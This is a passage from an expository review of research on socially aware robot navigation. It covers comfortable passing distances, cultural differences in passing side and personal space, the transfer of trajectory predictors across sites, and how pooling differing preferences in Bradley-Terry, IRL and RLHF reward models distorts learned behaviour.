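In most of these experiments, a robot approaches someone, whereas a delivery robot mostly goes past people. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, compared nine passing distances between a humanoid robot and people who were walking. Comfort generally rises with distance and seems to level off at about 1 metre.

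The side also matters. In two laboratory tests in Eindhoven, 41 people stood still while a robot drove past them at 0.35 metres per second, then rated their comfort from 1 to 7. Twenty of them met Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, and the others met a lower, boxy industrial vehicle. The average ratings were:

| Where the robot passed | Humanoid robot | Industrial vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 5.5 | 5.4 |
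| On the right | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| On the left | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Behind | 4.2 | 4.9 |

People were least comfortable when the robot passed behind them, especially when it was the humanoid. When the humanoid passed on their left or right, they preferred it to come from the front. Their comfort did not differ reliably between left and right, which fits the view that people choose a side of the pavement by convention rather than for comfort.

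A closeness score that depends only on distance, like the one in the worked example, would treat the front and the back alike. It is less clear whether the difference between front and back is specific to robots. In studies of people approaching other people, some found that the person being approached needs more room behind them, some found that they need more in front, and others found that they need the same amount in every direction. The participants were also concentrating on the robot because they had to rate it. Someone busy with a phone might not notice a robot behind them, and might be more startled by one that suddenly appeared in front.

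*Comfortable Crossing Strategies for Robots* (2024) found that people were more comfortable when a robot crossing their path didn't change direction, and concluded that predictability affects comfort more strongly than distance does. People signal to each other where they are going in many small ways, such as a glance or a turn of the shoulders. A robot that copies only the distances people keep won't give those signals, so it may need to keep a larger distance to make people equally comfortable.

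### Do people forgive a robot more readily?

Joosse and colleagues put a person and a robot in the same role, which none of the experiments described so far did. They recruited 85 people, mainly at the University of Amsterdam. Each participant stood in front of a "Where's Waldo?" poster and looked for five characters, two of whom the experimenters had removed so that nobody could finish early. After a minute, an actor or a robot approached from the right and stood much too close. For 42 participants, it was an actor of their own sex who ignored them and avoided eye contact. For the other 43, it was a robot about 140 cm tall. Both the actors and the robot moved at either 0.4 or 1.0 metres per second.

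Two coders then watched the videos and scored 21 kinds of reaction. The overall score could range from 3 to 15. It averaged 11.3 for the actor and 9.7 for the robot, a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The faster approach did not produce a stronger reaction to either. Joosse and colleagues conclude that people are more lenient when a robot breaks the norm. They compare this to parents forgiving a young child who doesn't know better.

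The score shows only that participants reacted more to a person than to a robot, both positively and negatively. One of its three components counts *positive* reactions, such as pleasant facial expressions and leaning towards the visitor, and people showed more of these to the actor as well. The negative component includes looking at the visitor, although people whose space has been invaded often look away. Participants may have been more lenient towards the robot, or they may simply smile and look at people more than at machines.

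The third component, physical avoidance (how far people stepped away and how many steps they took), did not differ between the actor and the robot. Position data alone, which is all that most pedestrian datasets record, would therefore have shown no difference between the two encounters. The task may have contributed to this result, because people absorbed in a poster have a reason to stay where they are.

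The robot also differed from the actors in height and noise, not only in being a machine. It was shorter, and its motors were audible in an otherwise silent room, while the actors wore flat shoes and may have taken people by surprise. Joosse and colleagues calculate that they needed 136 participants for adequate statistical power, and they acknowledge that their earlier analysis of this experiment led to premature conclusions.

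A second experiment followed up on the noise and height by varying the robot's sound, speed and size. Sound that signalled what the robot was about to do improved people's impression of its approach. However, some participants in Eindhoven said they were uneasy because they could hear the robot behind them and feel the floor vibrate, but couldn't see where it was going.

### Do national differences carry over?

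If people apply their local norms to robots, the distances they prefer from robots should also differ between countries. Joosse, Poppe and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group*, surveyed 181 people online in China, the United States and Argentina. They asked how appropriate it was for a robot to approach a group in various ways. Respondents generally preferred the robot to stay out of the intimate zone. Chinese respondents accepted closer approaches than Americans did, and Argentinians answered much like Americans.

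This is nearly the reverse of Hall's division, which puts Latin America in the contact class and Asia in the noncontact class. The result for Argentina is also hard to reconcile with the 42-country survey, in which Argentinians preferred the smallest distance from strangers of any nationality. Perhaps Chinese respondents were more used to robots or liked them more, in which case the answers reflected attitudes to robots as much as norms about space.

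With about 60 people per country, a comparison between two countries would usually detect a difference of half a standard deviation but would often miss a smaller one. Argentinians may therefore differ from Americans by an amount the survey missed. Everyone also answered online, without a real robot coming near them.

Eresha, Häring and colleagues tested Arabs and Germans, two groups that Hall would expect to differ, in *Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots* (2013). The two groups expected different distances between themselves and a robot. In a second experiment, the robots kept those distances themselves, but the results on which distances people preferred were inconclusive.

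*My Telepresence, My Culture?* (2018) studied the person driving the robot. A telepresence robot carries a screen and camera so that someone far away can move around a building and talk to people there. In an online experiment, 774 people in the United States and India steered a simulated one. The distances they kept differed between the two countries, consistent with earlier research on people. Hall's division does not predict this difference, because both countries are in its noncontact class.

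This is the largest of the cross-cultural studies, but it provides the least evidence about what people want from a robot. The operators were keeping a distance from other people through a machine, so it would be surprising if their habits had vanished. Because the study is so large, even a small difference could be statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, the study could usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be about 6 cm if the operators varied as much as the Croatians in the 2013 survey.

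This does matter in practice for IRL, because Kim and Pineau, Xu and colleagues, and Kathuria and colleagues all learned reward functions from people who steered a robot. If operators steer by the distances customary in their own country, the reward function will reflect those distances, even if every pedestrian the robot met during training came from somewhere else.

### Learning from the people the robot passes

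Engineers can record how people want the robot itself to behave, which avoids having to assume that the distances people keep from each other also apply to robots. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020) had 13 people push a robot with a force-sensitive shell along the path they wanted it to take past them. The bystanders gave the demonstrations themselves, so no operator had to guess what they would like.

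Kollmitz's doctoral thesis, *Perception and Learning for Mobile Robots in Populated Environments* (2021), describes the experiment in more detail. Each participant stood in the middle of a university hallway in Freiburg while the robot drove towards them at 0.4 metres per second, and pushed it aside on two runs. Maximum-entropy IRL then fitted a reward function in under two minutes. The robot drove past twice more on paths drawn from that function. The participant could correct it again, and the program then refitted the function.

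The function penalises long paths, departures from the shortest path, and closeness to the person. The closeness penalty is:

penalty = *a* exp(−*σd*²)

Here *d* is the distance to the person, *a* is the penalty at zero distance, and *σ* (sigma) sets how quickly the penalty fades with distance. The engineer in the worked example fixed the closeness scores in advance, but this program learns both *a* and *σ*, so the demonstrations can determine how wide the personal space is and how much it matters. The comfort ratings in Eindhoven followed a curve of the same form, which gives some independent support for using it. The penalty for leaving the shortest path is also useful because it affects how early the robot begins to swerve, which shows people that it has detected them.

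Pushing the robot was easy. On an obstacle course with no autonomous driving, everyone pushed it through in 25 seconds or less, while half of the people inexperienced with a joystick needed more than 30 seconds to steer it through with one. Three of the 13 participants disliked the physical contact, and one said she felt uneasy when the robot drove straight at her and she didn't know how it would react.

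At the end, the robot drove itself past each participant three times. One path came from the learned reward function, one was a replay of a path the participant had steered with a joystick, and one only avoided a collision. Everyone rated the collision-avoidance path as too close. Most people found the other two comfortable, but many still rated them as rather too close, including the joystick path they had chosen themselves.

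Kollmitz offers two explanations. People may accept a smaller distance when they know they can influence the robot, and want a larger one when they can't. They may also put up with slightly unpleasant behaviour before they intervene. Some participants didn't touch the robot at all in the second round, yet later said it had passed too close. The program used those runs as demonstrations, so it treated paths that people had only tolerated as the paths they wanted.

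So even when the person is the teacher and the demonstration uses the right robot in an open hallway, behaviour can understate how much room people want. Because the direction of this error is known, it is easier to correct than most of the ambiguities in the previous section. An engineer could increase the clearance until people stop describing it as too close.

People can demonstrate paths for a robot without touching it. *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* describes a controller that learns one person's preferences from a few paths demonstrated in virtual reality. Its users found it more comfortable than classical methods. These paths need not stay within arm's reach, but when people control the robot, they may still demonstrate less distance than they want.

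## Do models trained on one population work on another?

Thirteen people in a Freiburg hallway taught a robot how much room they wanted from it by pushing it aside. People in Singapore might want more or less, and recording more people in Freiburg would not show whether they do. Few researchers have directly tested whether norms learned from one population hold for another. The side on which people pass is the easiest norm to check, because a robot that chooses the wrong side ends up face to face with somebody.

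### A wheelchair that learned to keep right

Johnson and Kuipers's *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning* (2018) describes a robotic wheelchair, Vulcan, that learned to keep right by counting where people walked. Vulcan's map divides a building into corridors, places and the gateways between them. For each pedestrian in a corridor, the program recorded a position from 0 at the walker's left wall to 1 at the right wall, then counted how often people used each part of that range. It did the same at gateways. The route planner then penalised driving where people seldom walked. This method is simpler than IRL because the program does not infer what the walkers wanted and treats any lopsided pattern as a norm.

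Because the scale is relative to the walls, the rule also applies in buildings the wheelchair has never visited. Johnson and Kuipers tested it on a loop of corridors at the University of Michigan, running the wheelchair for about 90 minutes each with and without the learned rule. The people it met did not know about the experiment. The wheelchair's average position was 0.48 without the rule, almost the middle of the corridor, and 0.66 with it. The share of oncoming pedestrians who passed on the expected side rose from 59.5% of 42 pedestrians without the rule to 88.5% of 61 with it.

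The wheelchair passed people at almost the same distance with the rule (0.52 metres) as without it (0.50 metres). A separate part of the planner controlled that distance, using preferences the engineers had set, so Vulcan had learned a convention but nothing about comfort.

In Tokyo, where people keep left, the same rule would steer the wheelchair into the path of oncoming pedestrians. Nobody has tried this with Vulcan, but there is little doubt about the result because the rule specifies only a position in the corridor. The wheelchair might do worse there than one with no rule, which would drive down the middle and let other people choose a side. However, the same program should learn to keep left if it observed local pedestrians.

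The pedestrians in Michigan also moved about 15 to 20 cm further to their right when Vulcan followed the rule. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that people found the wheelchair easier to predict and so followed the norm more closely. A simpler explanation is that a wheelchair on one side of a corridor leaves more room on the other. Either way, a robot that follows another population's rule could lead people to leave their usual side, and an engineer who recorded those people would underestimate how strong the local convention is.

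Even within one country, the correct side of a corridor can depend on the vehicle. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) showed 116 people in the United States and Canada sketches of a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport terminal. The cart could reach 9.5 mph, about three times walking pace. When everyone in a corridor was walking the same way, respondents who imagined themselves as pedestrians preferred the cart to drive on the left, most often citing the traffic rule that faster vehicles use the left. A cart that had learned to keep right from watching pedestrians would therefore overtake them on the wrong side.

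The respondents' answers also depended on whether they imagined themselves as the pedestrian or as a passenger in the cart. When the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian, people in the pedestrian's role mostly chose to step right and let it through, and several said that having it behind them made them anxious. Those in the passenger's role mostly wanted the cart to wait. Golchoubian and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so where people came from doesn't explain this difference. A cart trained on its passengers' preferences might wait behind a pedestrian who wants it to pass.

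### What ACME recorded

ACME, which Marpally and colleagues described in a preprint in July 2026, is the best available dataset for comparing pedestrians in several countries. It contains 29.35 hours of data from robots that people steered through crowds, and 43.5 hours of pedestrian tracks from overhead cameras. Software produced the tracks, and people checked and corrected them.

| Site | Country | Robot | Overhead video (hours) | Pedestrian paths |
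|---|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | Singapore | Robot dog | 10.0 | 31,848 |
| Miraikan science museum | Japan | Suitcase robot | 12.4 | 21,322 |
| Keio University | Japan | Suitcase robot | 3.8 | 5,095 |
| University of Bonn | Germany | Robot dog | 7.3 | 4,892 |
| University of Michigan | United States | Service robot | 5.1 | 3,728 |
| George Mason University | United States | Wheeled rover | 2.3 | 3,186 |
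| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | Suitcase robot | 2.7 | 1,987 |
| University of Extremadura | Spain | Service robot | None | None |

The Spanish site had no overhead camera, so comparisons of how pedestrians move cover only four of the five countries. Nearly three-quarters of the paths come from Singapore and the museum, so any average over the whole dataset mostly describes those two places.

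### Passing side in four countries

To find out which side people keep to, Marpally and colleagues took every pair of moving pedestrians who came within 4 metres of each other. They recorded where each person was, relative to the other's direction of travel, when the two were closest. If two people meet head-on and both keep right, each has the other on the left.

Pedestrians in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly passed on the right. In the United States, they did so in open areas at Michigan, in wide corridors at all three universities and in narrow corridors at Carnegie Mellon. In Japan and Singapore, people tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but the tendency was weaker overall and less pronounced in narrow corridors. These preferences fit the side of the road on which each country drives.

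The tendency may be weaker in Japan and Singapore for reasons other than people there caring less about the convention. The convention is visible only when pedestrians approach each other from opposite directions. When two people walk side by side in the same direction, one has a neighbour on the left and the other on the right, so the pair adds equally to both counts, as does one person overtaking another. The description of the analysis does not mention removing companions, and a science museum probably has many of them. Marpally and colleagues also note that people at the crowded Asian sites often followed each other closely, which put more of the encounters in front and behind.

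Differences between the robots don't easily explain the difference between countries. Pedestrians kept right at all three American sites, though each site used a different robot. Carnegie Mellon and the two Japanese sites used the same kind of suitcase robot, yet people at Carnegie Mellon passed on the right and people at the Japanese museum tended to pass on the left.

### Why personal space looked similar

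Marpally and colleagues used the same encounters to estimate personal space by averaging the closest distance between people in each direction. In open areas, the average distance to people in front was similar everywhere, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. This seems to conflict with the 42-country survey, in which national averages for strangers differed by up to about 60 cm.

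The survey was about the closest distance people tolerate in conversation, while the gap in ACME was often between people walking the same way, which depends on how fast both are walking and how crowded the place is. Pedestrians in different countries might all follow a stranger at 2 metres but still differ in how close they think that stranger should stand in conversation.

The 4-metre limit also shrinks the differences between populations. If people in one city never come within 0.5 metres of each other and people in another never come within 1 metre, but the closest distances in both are spread evenly up to 4 metres, the averages are 2.25 and 2.5 metres. A 50 cm difference in what people will tolerate then appears as 25 cm. On this assumption, the survey's full range would shrink to about 30 cm. None of ACME's five countries was among the five highest or five lowest in the survey, so the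 differences between them were probably much smaller than the survey's full range to begin with.

The layout of a site had a clearer effect. In Singapore, at the museum and in Michigan, people left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas. Each comparison is within a single site, so national culture cannot explain the difference. The earlier corridor calculation gave the same result, with smaller gaps even though preferences had not changed. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing much of the difference in side clearance between countries to culture, because two corridors labelled "wide" may differ in width.

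In corridors, people in the United States and Singapore left more room in front, close to 2.5 metres. Grouping countries by region would separate these two, and their pedestrians keep to opposite sides. This agreement is too little evidence for a theory, but it shows that two populations can share one norm and differ on another.

### How much of the difference is due to country?

Germany and Singapore each have one site with overhead tracking, so the data can't separate the effect of the country from that of the site. People walked faster in Bonn and Singapore than elsewhere, but all of Bonn's recordings and many of Singapore's were made outdoors. People walked slowly at the two Japanese sites, but both were crowded, and museum visitors stop to look at exhibits. Marpally and colleagues found that walking speeds at each site were similar in open areas and corridors. They conclude that culture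 and the general character of a location affect speed more than layout does. The evidence supports their conclusion about layout, but it can't show how much of the difference in speed between sites is due to culture and how much to location.

Seven of the eight sites are university campuses. This makes the comparison fairer because the settings are similar, but it may also hide differences between countries. Students in Bonn and Michigan are similar in age and education, and may walk more alike than other Germans and Americans do. A delivery robot trained on campus data would also have few examples of small children or elderly people from any of the five countries.

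In ACME's speech recordings, a difference between robots could easily be mistaken for a difference between cultures. The Japanese recordings contain far less speech than those from Singapore and Spain, although the two pairs of sites have similar amounts of data. Marpally and colleagues attribute this to the way people operated the robots. The operators in Singapore and Spain worked from a distance and could make the robot say phrases such as "Excuse me". At the Japanese sites, a person held the suitcase robot by its handle and spoke to pedestrians directly. Pedestrians responded to this person, who was good at moving through crowds and rarely needed to say anything.

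The team hopes to run several robots at the same location. That would separate the effect of the robot from that of the site, but separating the effect of the site from that of the country would still require more sites in each country.

### Forecasting pedestrians somewhere new

A trajectory predictor forecasts where a pedestrian will walk next, often so that a robot can plan around them. Marpally and colleagues tested five predictors on ACME after training them on ETH and UCY, two small outdoor datasets with about 42 minutes of recordings in total. Each predictor received 3.2 seconds of a person's movement and forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The table gives the average error over those 4.8 seconds, then the error at the end, both in metres.

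| Predictor | ETH and UCY | ACME, everyone | ACME, moving pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGAN | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 1.50 |
| AgentFormer | 0.23 / 0.47 | 0.30 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 1.05 |
| SGNet | 0.22 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 1.39 |
| TUTR | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.31 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 1.09 |
| MoFlow | 0.21 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 1.06 |

Every program did worse on ACME. The last column is the fairer comparison, because ACME includes many people who stand still and are very easy to forecast, while most people in ETH and UCY are walking. For moving pedestrians, the average error rose from about 0.24 to 0.62 metres, which matters for a robot designed to stay a metre away from people.

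Marpally and colleagues take this as evidence that predictors generalise poorly across cultures and places. The predictors do generalise poorly to ACME, but the results don't establish that culture is the cause. The team reports one figure for the whole dataset, not one per country, and ACME also includes indoor scenes and a very wide range of speeds and crowding. The benchmark has no predictor trained on ACME, so part of the increase may be because these pedestrians are hard for any program to forecast.

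The scoring could also hide the failure that matters most here, because only the best of each program's 20 forecasts for a pedestrian counted. A program might make 19 forecasts that a pedestrian in Singapore will step right, as people do in Germany, and one that the pedestrian will step left. It could still get a good score if the pedestrian stepped left, but a robot that planned around the other 19 forecasts would be in the way.

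Marpally and colleagues ran a similar test on two programs, ViNT and NoMaD, that steer robots using camera images. Both had been trained partly on SCAND, an earlier collection of robot drives. ViNT's error in predicting the robot's final position was 0.46 metres on SCAND and 0.85 on ACME. But the error was nearly as large, 0.83 metres, on the recordings Nguyen and colleagues made with sensor helmets, and NoMaD did slightly worse on those recordings than on ACME. Moving the camera from a robot to a walking person's head may therefore reduce accuracy about as much as ACME's mixture of countries does.

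Some models carry over to a new place. Gonon and Billard's models were trained on data from a shopping mall and outperformed the constant-velocity model on a university campus. The models relied mainly on anticipating collisions, which people everywhere have reason to avoid. If that is why they worked, features tied to physical risk should transfer better than features that reflect local habits, but nobody has tested this across countries.

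*Simulating urban pedestrian crowds of different cultures* gives simulated pedestrians explicit cultural attributes taken from social science and compares their movements with videos from Iraq, Israel, England, Canada and France. It reports that the model faithfully reproduces pedestrian movement in all five countries. This suggests that cultural settings can be useful, but it doesn't show that settings for one country fail in another. Evidence of that would be, for example, the settings for France doing noticeably worse on the videos from Iraq.

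### Bumping into people in the United States and Israel

Few studies have run the same encounter in two countries. Xiao, Mead and Mirsky (2023), in *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation*, repeated an earlier US experiment in Israel. Members of the research team, rather than robots, walked straight towards pedestrians on a busy campus and stepped left or right when they were about a metre away. Sometimes they looked in the direction they were about to step, and sometimes in the opposite one. The researchers recorded a "full" conflict if the two people gently bumped into each other, and a "partial" one if they brushed past or had to swerve abruptly.

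People bumped into each other in about 3 of 145 encounters in the United States and 38 of 100 in Israel, as calculated from the percentages in the paper. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. Xiao and colleagues think it suggests that people in Israel are less averse to contact, and they warn that a robot from one country might seem too timid or too aggressive in the other.

The setting may explain some of the difference, however. The American encounters took place in an indoor hallway and the Israeli ones on an outdoor pavement with barriers, and a tighter space would produce more bumps anywhere. Different local walkers also played the researcher's part in each country. If the Israeli walkers were bigger, faster or slower to give way, they would have caused more collisions. As in the single-file experiments, there is only one group per country. Nobody asked the pedestrians whether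 they minded being bumped, so the number of bumps may measure how often contact happens but not how well people tolerate it.

The partial conflicts are harder to interpret because the paper's two breakdowns of the Israeli encounters disagree. About 13 of the 100 encounters were partial conflicts when sorted by where the researcher was looking, but about 45 were when sorted by the direction of the step. Both breakdowns give 38 full conflicts, so that is the only Israeli figure worth relying on.

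Xiao and colleagues also conclude that keeping right is the default in the United States but not in Israel. In the American hallway, 46% of encounters led to a conflict when the researcher stepped left and 31% when the researcher stepped right. A standard test on all conflicts gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is suggestive at best, though the difference is significant for partial conflicts alone. In Israel, full contact was about equally common on both sides, at 35% and 40%. Israel drives on the right, so if the result is real, the link between driving and walking is weaker than ACME suggests. But with only 100 encounters, the study had less than an even chance of detecting a difference as large as the American one.

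Looking the wrong way caused problems in both countries, although Xiao and colleagues give this finding little emphasis. It raised the share of encounters with any conflict from 25% to 48% in the United States, and the share with full contact from 23% to 54% in Israel. People in both countries apparently use a walker's gaze to judge where that person is going. A robot with some equivalent of a gaze might be able to use the same signal in both, even if it needed different settings for how closely to pass.

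### The same people in a hurry

A population can change without people moving between countries. In the PopNavShift simulations, Tan and colleagues gave a language model the profiles of 600 invented people and asked it how each would react to a robot in eight situations. They used fixed formulas to turn the answers into seven settings for each person, including walking speed, willingness to give way and desired clearance. They then compared three ways of steering a robot: swerving late, pulling aside early and waiting, and sharing collision avoidance with the pedestrian. They tested each method on 312 encounters in each of eight populations, for a total of 7,488 simulated runs.

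Giving 202 of these people a deadline, as the first section described, reversed 22.4% of comparisons between steering methods by average pedestrian delay and 23.9% by the delay to the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians, but only 8.6% by robot travel time. The deadline reduced pedestrians' delays when the robot swerved late or shared the work of avoiding a collision, but increased them when the robot pulled aside early. An operator who chose the early-yielding robot after testing it on unhurried pedestrians might therefore regret the choice when using it among people in a hurry.

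The test concerns a change of situation, not of culture. The team left demographic details out of the language model's prompts and says that the populations do not represent particular cities or cultures. None of the three steering methods had learned from a population, so the study shows how a choice between robots may fail to transfer but does not test whether a trained model would.

The percentages depend on how the simulated pedestrians move. In encounters that all three robots completed under both movement models, the reversal rate for robot travel time was 3.2% with the main model and 2.4% with the alternative. For average pedestrian delay, it was 10.5% with the main model and 35.2% with the alternative. Pedestrian delay was the more sensitive measure under both movement models, and also when a second language model supplied the answers. That pattern is probably more reliable than the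 22.4% figure.

### Which norms fail to transfer?

The passing side does not transfer between populations, and this finding is about as well supported as any in the field. In recordings from four countries, the side on which pedestrians pass is consistent with the side on which people drive, and a "keep right" rule cannot be correct where people keep left. However, none of these studies ran a robot trained in one country through crowds in another. The Israeli result also suggests that engineers should check the local habit rather than infer it from traffic laws.

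Tolerance of contact may differ greatly between countries, but the evidence comes from one site in each. The evidence for differences in distance is weaker still. ACME shows that people leave less room at their sides in corridors, but no test here shows a learned distance failing because the people were of a different nationality, though this may well happen. Training a robot in Argentina and testing it in Romania would be a good way to check.

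Researchers could investigate this further with ACME's existing recordings. They could train a predictor on wide corridors in Michigan and test it on wide corridors at the other two American universities, then in Singapore and Japan. If the error rose much more in Asia than at the other American campuses, a difference between populations would become a more likely explanation. They could then flip the Asian recordings left to right and repeat the test, scoring only the predictor's most likely forecast. If the extra error disappeared, the side on which people pass each other would have caused it, and an engineer could fix the problem with one left-right switch. Any extra error that remained would have to come from something that flipping doesn't change, such as crowding, walking speed or how much room people want.

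## What happens when data from different populations are pooled?

Engineers usually want as much data as they can get, so they often merge recordings from many people and places and fit one model to all of them. That model represents a single set of preferences, even if the people in the data wanted different things. The fitting method determines how their preferences are combined, and the engineers may never have thought of this as a choice.

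The problem is easiest to see when people compare options directly, because everyone answers the same question.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Preference learning usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score, *u*, and:

probability of choosing *a* over *b* = exp(*u*(*a*)) / (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*)))

This is the exponential rule from maximum-entropy IRL with two options and scores instead of costs. Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, people choose each option half the time. If they differ by 1, people choose the higher-scoring option 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time.

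Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. With only two options, the difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares.

In an invented example, 100 people watch a robot pass at 0.8 metres and then at 1.3 metres, and say which they prefer. Seventy choose 0.8 metres and thirty choose 1.3. The fitted difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This represents a mild preference for 0.8 metres shared by everyone, as if each person would choose that distance seven times out of ten.

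The real group might consist of 70 people who always want 0.8 metres and 30 who always want 1.3. Asking everyone twice would reveal this, because all of them would repeat their first answer. If everyone were instead like the model's typical person, who wants 0.8 metres 70% of the time and 1.3 metres the other 30%, only 58% would repeat it. But a dataset with one anonymous answer per person looks the same in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary.

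A robot that maximises the fitted score will pass at 0.8 metres every time, so three people in ten will always get the distance they didn't want. It would do the same if the difference in score were 0.01 instead of 0.85, so the size of the minority has no effect on its behaviour.

Averaging the preferred distances gives 0.95 metres, which nobody preferred but which might still be a reasonable compromise. If people's discomfort grows with the square of the gap between the distance they want and the one they get, 0.95 metres causes the least total discomfort. If discomfort grows in simple proportion to the gap, 0.8 metres is best. The 100 answers don't show how discomfort grows.

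### Pooling as a hidden vote

With more than two options, pooling can have stranger results. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied comparisons that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data the program receives, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, with unlimited data and equally many comparisons of every pair, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is based on the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

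Suppose the engineers add distances of 1.6 and 2.0 metres to the test. The 70 people like a distance less the further it is from 0.8 metres. The other 30 like 1.3 metres best, then 1.6, then 2.0, and dislike 0.8 metres most.

| Distance | Preferred to 0.8 m | Preferred to 1.3 m | Preferred to 1.6 m | Preferred to 2.0 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1.3 m | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |
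| 1.6 m | 30% | 0% | – | 100% | 43% |
| 2.0 m | 30% | 0% | 0% | – | 10% |

The robot now passes at 1.3 metres, although people's preferences haven't changed and neither new distance is anyone's favourite. The fitted model also predicts that 57% of people prefer 1.3 metres to 0.8, but only 30% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failing of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

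The engineers got 1.3 metres because of which distances they happened to test. Someone could defend it as the fairer answer, since it is everyone's first or second choice, but the engineers didn't choose it for that reason.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If 11 of the 70 people claimed to like 1.3 metres least, the robot would go back to 0.8 metres.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Perhaps the 70 people barely mind 1.3 metres, at one point of discomfort each, while the 30 find 0.8 metres frightening, at ten points each. Passing at 0.8 metres then causes 300 points of discomfort in total and passing at 1.3 metres causes 70, but the original two-distance test would still favour 0.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about grants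 for poorer students, so it learns to mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

A better algorithm cannot always fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them, do not always contain enough information to recover average utility. Other information might help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also using the time people take to answer, based on a psychological model in which stronger preferences produce faster choices. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so it could overestimate the strength of a hasty person's preferences.

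Ratings out of 100 would record strength directly, but people use such scales differently. *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling these ratings produces a model of an average rater who matches no actual rater.

Engineers can also change the voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that reweighting the comparisons can make the fitted scores respect majorities. It reports the same result when a single rater judges each pair, though the "majority" for that pair is then one person. In the example, majority rule would bring back 0.8 metres and the problem of the frightened minority. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, pooled comparisons recover only the result of some rule for combining people's answers, not a neutral human preference.

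### One reward function for two towns

The same fault appears when IRL learns from a mixture of people. Suppose people in two towns walk through corridors with the same three paths and detours as the wide corridor in the worked example. People in Town A hate walking further and don't much mind closeness, while people in Town B mind closeness a lot. An engineer pools equal numbers of recordings from each town.

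| Recordings | Pass at 0.5 m | Pass at 1.0 m | Pass at 1.5 m | Closeness weight | Detour weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 60% | 38% | 2% | 1.05 | 10.86 |
| Town B | 2% | 38% | 60% | 5.58 | 4.06 |
| Pooled | 31% | 38% | 31% | 0.54 | 1.22 |

Both pooled weights are lower than in either town, rather than somewhere in between. The program can represent disagreement only as randomness, which makes the weights smaller. The pooled weights therefore suggest that people care little about closeness or detours, although each town cares a good deal about at least one of them.

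The ratio of the pooled weights is also wrong for both towns. It implies that people would walk an extra 44 cm to remove one unit of closeness, but people in Town A would walk an extra 10 cm and people in Town B an extra 1.4 metres.

The pooled model fits the recorded corridors perfectly, so testing it there would not reveal the problem. In the corridor with the pillar, where the detours are longer, the model predicts that 32% of people will pass at 1 metre. Only 18% of the mixed crowd would do so, because nearly everyone from Town A would take the closest path.

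*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that a single reward function does not model experts with different intentions well. Even one person's behaviour can be a mixture. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of drivers near a motorway junction, whose style changes before, during and after a merge. If the recordings are unlabelled, a program that looks for several reward functions also has to work out which recording belongs to which function.

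Some methods for learning from mixed demonstrators assume that everyone shares the same underlying preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models each person as acting on the true reward weights plus a personal deviation, which it treats as a flaw in that person's judgement. This makes sense if some people are better than others at steering a wheelchair through a crowd. Applied to the two towns, the method would treat at least one town's preferences as a mistake.

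### From pedestrians to raters of chatbots

There is much more evidence about pooling from language models than from robots. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, and these choices are the observed behaviour, as pedestrians' movements are for robots. A second program, the reward model, learns from the choices to score answers, and the developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the widely used way to fit those scores.

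Chatbot raters see both answers and say which is better, so when 30% of them reject the popular answer, they probably do prefer the other one. The distance a pedestrian keeps depends on the corridor and the other person as well as on preference. The research on chatbots is therefore good evidence about what happens when someone pools differing preferences, but it can't show how much preferences about distance differ.

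Explicit judgements aren't a perfect guide either. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people what mattered to them in a chatbot, then had them rate real answers. Their stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices.

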